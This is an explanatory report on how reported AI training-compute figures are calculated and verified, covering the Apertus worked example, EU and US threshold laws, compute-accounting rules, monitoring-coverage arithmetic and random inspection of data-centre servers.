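# Monitoring coverage and the credibility of reported AI training compute

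## What a training-compute figure claims and how it is calculated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations attributed to training one AI model. Developers of large models publish the figure or report it to regulators, and some laws and proposed international agreements attach duties to models trained with more than a given amount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the size of the main training run is sometimes a proxy for the risk a system poses, which is harder to measure.

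A training-compute figure usually comes from the operator, the party that runs the data centre and controls its hardware and software. To check the figure, a verifier (an outsider such as a regulator, an auditor or another state) needs evidence from the machines or their surroundings, such as power readings or job logs. This evidence rarely covers everything the operator owns. Coverage is the share of the operator's chip time for which the verifier has usable measurements or records. How much coverage a credible report needs depends first on what the reported figure means.

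### The units

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or TPU, built for the arithmetic of AI models. Its work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. *ELECTRA* (2020), a language-model paper that is unusually explicit about how it counts FLOP, defines an operation as a mathematical operation, not a machine instruction. Many chips fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, but this is still usually counted as two operations.

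A GPU-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Converting GPU-hours into work done requires the utilisation, which is the number of operations the model's mathematics required divided by the number the chips could have done at their rated peak. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put utilisation at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

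*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) compares FLOP, time and electricity from a researcher's point of view. A FLOP count is useful for comparing models because it can be computed without knowing the hardware, but it leaves out memory access, communication between chips and idle capacity. Time and electricity include all of these but depend on the particular machine. This makes verification awkward, because an outsider can hope to measure time and electricity, while the declared figure is in FLOP.

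### Estimating from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass (running the model on a token to get a prediction) requires about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token.

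Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. *AC/DC* (2021), a paper on training with compressed networks, counts this as twice the forward pass: one forward pass's worth of operations to carry the error back through the layers, and the same again to compute the adjustment for the parameters. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and hence the standard estimate:

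Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the parameters to count are the active ones.

The factor of 6 is derived, but it also depends on convention. *ELECTRA* assumed that the backward pass costs the same as the forward pass, which reduces the factor to 4 and the total for the same run by one third. If a declaration gives a total without its method, readers can't tell which factor was used.

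The formula also omits part of the attention mechanism, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. These comparisons multiply intermediate results by each other rather than by parameters, and the compute they require grows with the length of the text. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calls the undercount negligible for short contexts. According to the paper, attention requires as much compute as the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's parameters, when the context is about three times as long as the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token).

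### Estimating from the hardware

The other route starts from the machines:

Training compute ≈ chips × time × rated peak per chip × utilisation

A verifier can count chips and look up their rated peak. It is harder to establish when the chips were working on this job and not another, but the main difficulty is utilisation. Operators usually calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the model's FLOP per token, then dividing by the peak. A hardware estimate that uses this figure already depends on the model estimate, so agreement between the two proves very little. Without an independent value for utilisation, chips and hours give only an upper bound on the compute used.

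### Model operations and hardware operations

Both formulas estimate model operations, which are the operations the mathematics requires. Chips may execute more than that, and the total they execute, including repeated and wasted work, is called hardware operations.

The most familiar reason for repeating computation is a shortage of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and for a large model these do not fit on the chips. The standard remedy is to discard most of them and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes full recomputation, which keeps only the activations at the boundaries between layers and recomputes everything in between. This adds a second forward pass, so the count above rises from the 6 FLOP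 per parameter per token that the mathematics requires to 8, a ratio of 4/3. Korthikanti and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, observed 30–40% more running time.

They also showed how far an operator can reduce recomputation. Training a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, they divided the activations better among the chips and used selective recomputation, which repeats only the steps where doing so saves much memory for little arithmetic. Utilisation in model operations rose from 42.1% to 54.2%. Applying the 4/3 ratio to the slower configuration puts its chips at about 56% of peak, so they were about as busy as the chips in the faster one, but less of their work counted as model operations.

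Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 because of substantial recomputation. Their figures are illustrative, and the second is a little high for recomputation alone, since repeating the forward pass once would bring the total to about 1.33 × 10^25. They add that hardware utilisation is easier to measure from outside than utilisation in model operations. The latter requires knowing the number of tokens processed, which takes more access than general chip readings provide.

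### A worked example: Apertus

Apertus is a language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 together with its data and training code. This openness makes it possible to calculate both estimates for the same model. *Apertus*, the technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes the larger version as a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 NVIDIA GH200 modules, each of which combines a GPU with a conventional processor.

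The short formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10^24, from a script that counts each major operation separately. The figures differ because the short formula leaves out attention over a context of 4,096 tokens, which comes to about 0.48 × 10^24 FLOP based on the model's published dimensions. The reported figure covers only the main run of 15 trillion tokens. It excludes the later stages that extended the context to 65,536 tokens, the fine-tuning and the smaller trial models.

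Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that 4,096 GH200 chips could realistically complete the training in about 90 days, including overheads, which is 8.8 million GPU-hours. NVIDIA rates the GH200 at roughly 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the dense 16-bit arithmetic this run used. At full utilisation, those GPU-hours would yield 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the reported figure, so the implied utilisation is about 21%.

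The technical report provides two other ways to estimate the duration. It gives around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, but calls this an underestimate because it excludes weight loading, early performance problems, failures and downtime. It also gives a measured speed at full scale of 723 tokens per second per chip. At 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, or a third of the peak.

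| Hours counted | GPU-hours | Implied utilisation | Energy at 560 W per module | Joules per model operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at the measured full-scale speed | 5.8 million | 33% | 3.2 GWh | 1.7 × 10^-12 |
| Reported main run | about 6 million | 32% | 3.4 GWh | 1.8 × 10^-12 |
| 90 days on 4,096 chips | 8.8 million | 21% | 5.0 GWh | 2.6 × 10^-12 |

All three rows describe the same 6.74 × 10^24 operations. Apertus ran at 21% if one includes the hours when chips were allocated but did no useful work, and at 33% if one excludes them.

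Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculated the 5 GWh in the energy column, which covers computing, from the chip-hours by assuming 560 watts per module, below the set limit of 660. Because it is not a meter reading, it cannot confirm the chip-hours. A genuine meter reading of 5 GWh for these chips would imply the declared 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 2.6 × 10^-12 joules per operation, but about 1.04 × 10^25 at 1.7 × 10^-12. The higher total is just over the 10^25 threshold at which EU law presumes that a model needs extra duties. To decide between these totals, a verifier would have to know how much of the time the chips had stood idle or repeated work.

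Rated peaks can mislead too, because a peak means little without its number format. The technical report lists a peak of 434 × 10^15 FLOP per second for Alps, the supercomputer that hosted the run. At that rate, the entire machine would need 180 days for a job that fewer than half of its GH200s could do in 90. The 434 figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, the standard for scientific simulation, and the same chips are many times faster on the shorter number formats that AI training uses.

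Training Apertus also involved work that did not contribute to the final model. The team saved a copy of the 70B model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, and expected a failure every few hours. Each failure erased the training done since the last copy. On the 8B model, the team tried a faster 8-bit format for about 300 billion tokens, but the model's error rose and they went back to the point where the trial began. Those tokens equal 2% of the smaller model's 15 trillion, and the formula based on final tokens does not count the compute used on them.

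### Accuracy and completeness

A verifier may want to test a declaration's accuracy, meaning that the run was as large as stated, or its completeness, meaning that no other large run took place. Baker and colleagues build their framework on the same division. They further divide completeness into whether data centres the verifier knows about were put to undeclared use and whether there are chips the verifier does not know about.

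Apertus does very well on accuracy, because anyone can recalculate its training compute from the published dimensions and token count, and the released code and intermediate copies of the model allow deeper checks. These checks don't show whether the reported compute is complete. Alps has 10,752 GH200s, so at least 6,656 of them were outside the run at any moment. Over 90 days at the same average pace, those could have performed about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, more than the declared run. Nobody suspects the Swiss of hiding a second model there, but knowledge of the machine's other users rules this out, not the Apertus figures. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine shared with climate and weather prediction and other simulations.

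Some proposed tools address only accuracy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor beside each accelerator to attach a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. A verifier could add up the FLOP behind one finished model by following the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started. The total would exclude chips that contributed nothing to that model, even if they had been doing other work.

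The two claims are logically separate but hard to check separately. If a run is declared at 10^25 FLOP on chips that executed 1.5 × 10^25, the extra 5 × 10^24 may come from recomputation or from a second, undeclared run, and the total is the same either way. An operator can therefore have reason to understate a run, to keep a model below a legal threshold, or to overstate it, to account for chip time that would otherwise need another explanation. Baker and colleagues list inflated declarations among the problems a verifier has to solve, and an accuracy check that looks only for understatement would miss them.

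### Where a verifier can measure

There are five levels at which measurement is possible, from the outside of the building inwards.

- At the site supply, a meter records all the electricity that enters, including what goes to cooling and lighting.
- At a switchboard or distribution panel, a meter records the share that goes to one hall or one group of racks.
- At the rack, a meter records a single cabinet of servers, with their processors and network equipment as well as their accelerators.
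- At the chip, built-in sensors report power, temperature and memory use, through software that the operator normally controls.
- In the job software, the scheduler records which chips worked on which job and for how long, and the training program logs its progress in steps and tokens.

Power meters at the first two levels are facility meters. On Alps, their readings would correspond only loosely to individual jobs, because software labels define the boundary between the machine's platforms. Coles and colleagues report that staff moved nodes into the Apertus partition during the campaign to meet release deadlines, without moving any equipment. Their engineers followed the run by combining progress indicators from the application logs with selected system telemetry. Every estimate of model operations needs the token count, which exists only at the level of the job software.

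## Self-reports: what the law asks for and what it leaves unchecked

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws with training-compute thresholds. Under each law, the company that trains a model works out for itself whether the model exceeds the threshold. Only the EU law clearly requires the company to send its training-compute total to a regulator.

### The EU threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

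The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they will already have had to allocate chips for it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should track compute through training and after release, because further work by the same company on the same model adds to its total. A notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it.

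Developers may use any method, provided that in their own best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions, but they don't have to measure anything. The guidelines describe both of the usual methods, which estimate compute from the model or from the hardware. Hardware-based estimates can depend heavily on an assumption. In the guidelines' example of an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours, the Commission assumed a utilisation of 50% and arrived at about 10^23 FLOP. The same assumption applied to the 6 million GPU-hours of the Apertus run would give 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, whereas its developers counted 6.74 × 10^24.

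The 30% margin also makes reports near the threshold ambiguous. If a developer that follows the guidelines reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be above or below 10^25.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission may request a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must cover computing resources and energy consumption, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines, including for wrong or misleading answers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

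If those answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) specifies that the office's access may extend to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. These are broad powers over a model, but none of these provisions mentions power meters or visits to a data centre, and a company may host a finished model on different machines from the ones that trained it. The Commission could probably demand job logs as additional information under Article 91, but the developer would still extract them. Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the whole evaluation unit has 36 people.

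### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

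All three mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the heaviest obligations fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither duty involves measuring computation or admitting an inspector to a data centre. The compute threshold only determines who is covered. A developer whose own count for its largest model is 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside these rules.

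Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and their reports must evaluate compliance with the law and assess the company's internal controls. An auditor could therefore choose to examine how the company counts compute. But the audit applies only to large developers covered by the law, so it would not catch a company that had wrongly concluded it was not covered.

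### The rescinded federal order

For a time, the US federal government asked for more than any of these states does. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The order required no measurements, and owners would have reported their own clusters. Still, these reports would have helped the government check whether a company had reported all its training, because a government that knows the company's total capacity can ask how it used the capacity that its reported runs don't account for. The reporting cut-off for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At the 33% utilisation that Apertus reached at full speed, a cluster of that size needs about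 five weeks to perform 10^26 operations. A company with a slightly smaller cluster could therefore have completed a reportable run without having to report the cluster.

### Which computation belongs to a model

Two developers who do the same work and report it honestly can still arrive at different totals, because each has to decide which computation to attribute to the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for making that decision, starting from the position that a developer should count all the compute it uses on a project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. The paper was a response to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had recommended leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of development. The European Commission's rule falls between these positions, and says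 developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exclusions.

**Failed and repeated runs.** Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count the compute for all of them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can leave out compute that helped only by teaching people something, so an abandoned run doesn't count if the developer keeps only the engineers' notes from it. The guidelines have no specific rule for work that a hardware failure destroys and the developer then repeats. This repeated work can be a small share of the total. The Apertus run saved a copy about every 24 minutes, so a failure would have destroyed 12 minutes of training on average, or 5% of the run if failures came every four hours.

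**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. If the original developer does it, the compute counts towards the same model. If another company does it, that company takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than one third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company has to notify anyone on the basis of compute. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which would close part of this gap.

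**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. If this text is not public, the guidelines require developers to count the compute used to generate it, including any text they discarded. For example, if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the text is public, that compute need not count, so a developer could lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but suggest counting the compute behind anything the same developer released shortly beforehand, for example in the previous six months.

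In **distillation**, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, whereas Casper and colleagues include it unless the teacher was freely available from someone else. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's abilities. They worry that if a rule exempts teachers, developers will shift as much of their spending as they can into training teachers. But their own rule complicates verification, because if one teacher has ten students, its training compute appears in ten totals, and the sum of those totals exceeds the computation the chips performed.

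In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the work is generating text. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If it trains on only one token in ten, every ten tokens take about 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on the one it keeps, so generation accounts for 77%.

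The Commission's annex on training compute has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its rule on discarded samples suggests that developers should count all 26 FLOP toward the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, the same annex counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, arguably 6 FLOP in this example.

How much this matters depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does, which few publish. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute after pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. They found little information from other companies. Generated text is also difficult for a verifier to classify, because a model performs the same forward passes whether it is generating text for training or answering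 paying customers, so somebody has to record what the text was for.

### One project on both sides of the threshold

In a hypothetical project, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters after abandoning a first attempt, from which it keeps only what its engineers learned. It also trains a larger teacher model, which writes some of the pre-training text. After pre-training, the developer applies reinforcement learning, using one in ten of the tokens the model generates.

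| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 5 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning: training on 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.3 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Teacher (200 billion parameters) writing 1 trillion tokens | 0.4 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
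| Abandoned first attempt, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | left out | counted |
| Training the teacher on 2.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 | left out | counted |
| **Total** | | **8.9 × 10^24** | **1.31 × 10^25** |

The project is below the EU threshold under the Commission's rule and above it under Casper and colleagues' rule. If the developer had downloaded a free teacher from another company, Casper and colleagues' rule would give 1.01 × 10^25 for the same student. Neither column includes recomputation to save memory. The Commission also excludes it, so the total it asks for counts model operations. Casper and colleagues would include it, which brings their total closer to what the hardware executed and therefore to what a power meter could register.

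A verifier would benefit from seeing the whole table, not just the total. Casper and colleagues propose something similar, an itemised report, open to audit, in which the developer justifies each estimate and exemption. They accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical. They would also exempt work intended only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show that it did not make the model more capable. With an itemised report, a verifier could recalculate the total under a different rule and compare the omitted items with the developer's other chip time.

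Their last two principles are to set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and to update the thresholds regularly. They recommend separate thresholds because developers can trade compute against cost. A developer can pay more for text written by people, which takes no compute, or use a lot of compute to generate text cheaply with models. Invoices are also easier to audit than operations. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current one would capture too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

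### What an outsider could confirm

A self-report commits the developer to a figure and a method, and in the EU a false report can lead to a fine. It also allows some consistency checks. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model, and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, far more than the 30% margin. They acknowledge that such comparisons would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies all the inputs.

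They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This may produce false alarms, since a distilled model can perform well on little compute and the Commission's rule doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model.

Stronger checks need records kept by someone other than the developer. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies could keep records for regulators, as banks do under money-laundering rules. They already hold billing data and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from other work and estimate how much compute it used, without looking at the customer's code or data. Executive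 Order 14110 had taken a step in this direction by requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

| Input to the estimate | Who else could confirm it | What that would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours of use | Cloud provider, from its bills | An upper limit on compute |
| Rated peak per chip | Chip manufacturer | The peak for each number format |
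| Utilisation | Cloud provider, in part | How busy the chips were, including with repeated work |
| Parameters | Regulator with access to the weights | The size of the model |
| Training tokens | Nobody, without the developer's logs | |
| Discarded text and abandoned runs | Nobody, without the developer's logs | |

Bills alone would often leave a wide range of possible compute totals. For Apertus, an invoice for the 8.8 million GPU-hours in the longest estimate would have been consistent with a total nearly five times the reported one, so it would not have shown whether the model was above or below 10^25 FLOP.

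Access is also a problem. Erben and colleagues point out that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would depend on other governments or on developers volunteering their cloud records. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud providers, and each would see only its own part. Some of the largest developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping duties to this internal use, but the chip-hours would then be another self-reported figure.

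## The arithmetic of coverage: how much unmonitored capacity a report can tolerate

A cloud bill or a power meter covers some of an operator's chips for some of the time. To judge whether a reported total is complete, a verifier has to work out how much computation could have taken place outside that coverage. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer used on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues use it for estimating the total computation on an operator's chips and subtracting the part that verified declarations explain. If the remainder is too small for a large training run, no undeclared run of that size took place on those chips. Scher and Thiergart describe the same argument in terms of chip-hours and note that it is difficult to make with most methods of classifying what chips are doing.

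### The balance

The difference is the unexplained remainder. It has two parts: the capacity of chips for which the verifier has no usable records, and the error in the records it does have. If c is coverage and e is the relative error on the monitored share, then:

Unexplained remainder ÷ total capacity = (1 − c) + c × e

If monitoring covers 90% of capacity with a 5% error, the verifier cannot account for the unmonitored 10% or for another 4.5% within the monitored share (5% of 90%). Together these make up 14.5% of capacity, so the verifier can rule out any undeclared run that would have needed more than that.

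This formula deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that the unmonitored chips ran at full speed for the whole period, that all the error in the monitored share hid computation, and that the operator could combine the computation from both sources into a single run. In practice, an operator would lose some of this capacity to failures and slow connections.

The result could also be too reassuring if other assumptions are false. The verifier must know the total capacity, which it won't if the operator's declaration omits whole sites. The error must not exceed e. The verifier also needs evidence of any idle time on monitored chips. Without it, a week in which a chip did nothing has to be counted in the remainder. A facility meter can help, because a hall of idle chips draws much less power than a busy one.

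Coverage should also be weighted by chip speed. Suppose an operator has 80,000 older chips and 20,000 newer ones that are four times as fast. If only the newer ones are unmonitored, the verifier has records for 80% of the chips but only half of the capacity.

### Estimating the explained part

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to calculate the balance. The simplest compares the number of chip-hours in which chips were active with the number the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently. A verifier can measure active chip-hours with, for example, electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers. Calculating the expected chip-hours requires a verified count of model operations, which depends on software records.

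Assuming that declared work ran efficiently prevents an operator from doing it quickly, reporting that it ran slowly and using the time saved for something else, but it can also make an honest operator look suspicious. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach about 50% utilisation. At that rate, the 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP of the Apertus run would account for 3.8 million GPU-hours. The highest estimate for the run was 8.8 million, so 57% of the GPU-hours would be unexplained, although nobody had hidden anything. Using the 33% utilisation that Apertus achieved at full speed would still leave about a third unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can realistically achieve, and helping less efficient operators to reach it.

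A second method accounts for operations instead of hours. The verifier estimates hardware operations from physical measurements and compares them with the declared model operations. Under the most cautious assumption, that the chips repeated no work, an operator that recomputed the whole forward pass to save memory would have a quarter of its hardware operations unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the parties agree on a maximum ratio of hardware to model operations.

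The third method counts an hour as explained only if the chip's physical behaviour, such as its pattern of power use, matches what the verified workload should produce. All three methods compare measurements with a verified declaration, so none of them counts any computation as explained from a meter reading alone.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The effect of measurement error depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, each with its own meter, and the meters are typically wrong by 10%, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total shrinks with the square root of the number of meters, to about 0.09%. But if a calibration fault makes every meter read 10% low, the total is also 10% low, and adding meters of the same type or measuring for longer will not correct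 it.

The more serious systematic errors come from converting one quantity into another. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that random noise in a power meter averages out over time, while uncertainty about the energy used per operation does not, because the operator controls the workload. In their worst case, measured on one type of NVIDIA chip, the computation that power readings could not exclude was larger than the chip's nominal capacity. With an error of that size, metering every chip would not reduce the computation left unaccounted for.

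In the balance, e should therefore mainly represent systematic error. An average error from tests on cooperative operators is not enough, because an operator with something to hide would choose the conditions where the method performs worst.

### A worked example

Take an operator with 100,000 accelerators, each able to sustain 10^15 FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the fleet can perform:

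10^5 × 10^15 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law applies, would take 12.9% of this capacity, or about 12,900 accelerators for the full 90 days. To exclude such a run, the verifier needs a remainder below 12.9%. If r is the run's share of capacity, rearranging the formula gives the coverage required:

c > (1 − r) ÷ (1 − e)

For a fleet of a million accelerators, the same run is only 1.3% of capacity.

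| Error on the monitored share | Coverage needed, 100,000 accelerators | Coverage needed, 1,000,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5% | 87.6% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 88.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 91.7% | impossible |
| 10% | 96.8% | impossible |
| 12.9% | full coverage is not enough | impossible |

With the smaller fleet, a verifier could tolerate some unmonitored chips and a moderate error. The method fails for the larger fleet with an error of 1.3%, even if every chip is monitored. At 5% error and full coverage, the compute left unaccounted for would be 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for nearly four runs of 10^26 FLOP. The right-hand column also applies to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a fleet of 100,000, because a run of that size is also 1.3% of that fleet's capacity.

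The required coverage is sensitive to how fast the chips could have trained a model. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If that were right, a verifier could exclude the run from a fleet of 100,000 H100s with perfect records for just over 40% of them. But the H100's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and at 34% of that, 38,000 chips would be enough, which raises the required coverage to 62%. It is safest to assume the highest speed the operator could plausibly have reached, since a hidden run might be more efficient than the declared ones.

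The amount of unexplained capacity a report can tolerate also depends on the accounting period. An operator with 4% of its capacity unexplained could not complete the run in 90 days, but could in about 290. A verifier that checks accounts quarterly therefore has to add up the unexplained capacity across several quarters, as well as check each quarter.

Ruling out a whole undeclared run is also easier than showing that a declared run was no larger than stated. Suppose the operator reports a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 2 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the total to 10^26, and that addition is 2.6% of what 100,000 accelerators can do in 90 days. If the operator could have used unmonitored chips to train the same model further, the verifier needs more than 97.4% coverage to rule this out, even with perfect measurements.

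Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres that are too small for a large run from monitoring, which would save effort. They warn that distributed training, in which several sites train one model together, undermines the exemption, and that an operator hiding a run would have a reason to train this way. Their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips. Three such sites would have 15% of the capacity in the 100,000-accelerator example, which is more than the run needs.

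They think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. If these limits were in place and checked, a verifier could rule out that the group was taking part in a large training run without knowing what it was computing, and so subtract its capacity from the remainder.

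### Inspecting a sample

Checking the records of every chip in detail would be expensive, so a verifier might choose some at random. Suppose k of N units are irregular, meaning that they took part in an undeclared run, and the verifier inspects n. The probability of choosing at least one irregular unit is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the sample is a small part of the whole, P is close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^n.

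*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing the fine-tuning of AI models, gives the example of a computation divided into 1,000 blocks. If 100 blocks are bad, checking 10 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is much less effective when problems are rare. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives an example in which each item has a 10% chance of inspection. An auditor then has a more than 99% chance of selecting at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one.

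A large training run uses many machines, which helps the inspector. The probabilities below are for the two fleets in the worked example, with servers as the units.

| Servers inspected | Chance of finding the run, 100,000 accelerators | Chance of finding the run, 1,000,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 12% |
| 22 | 95% | 25% |
| 34 | 99% | 36% |
| 232 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 356 | almost 100% | 99% |

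Inspecting 34 servers out of 12,500 is far less work than monitoring 87% of the fleet, but it doesn't replace monitoring, because every server must still keep reliable records for the whole period. Without them, an inspector who arrives in April can't learn what a server did in March. The figures in the table also hold only if inspectors recognise every irregular server they inspect. If they recognise only half, the verifier needs about 45 inspections instead of 22 for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

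*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system along these lines. Software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the model's weights at random, once every ten days on average. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and match the fingerprints to the operator's training records. A chip used continuously for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one fingerprint, so Shavit's formula multiplies the training run's share of the fleet by that probability.

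For a fleet of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would require 771 inspections because it occupies a much smaller share of the chips. The 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the compute limit, since a fingerprint from the first half of such a run could also come from a run that stopped within the limit. Shavit notes that a verifier can compensate by testing for half the limit.

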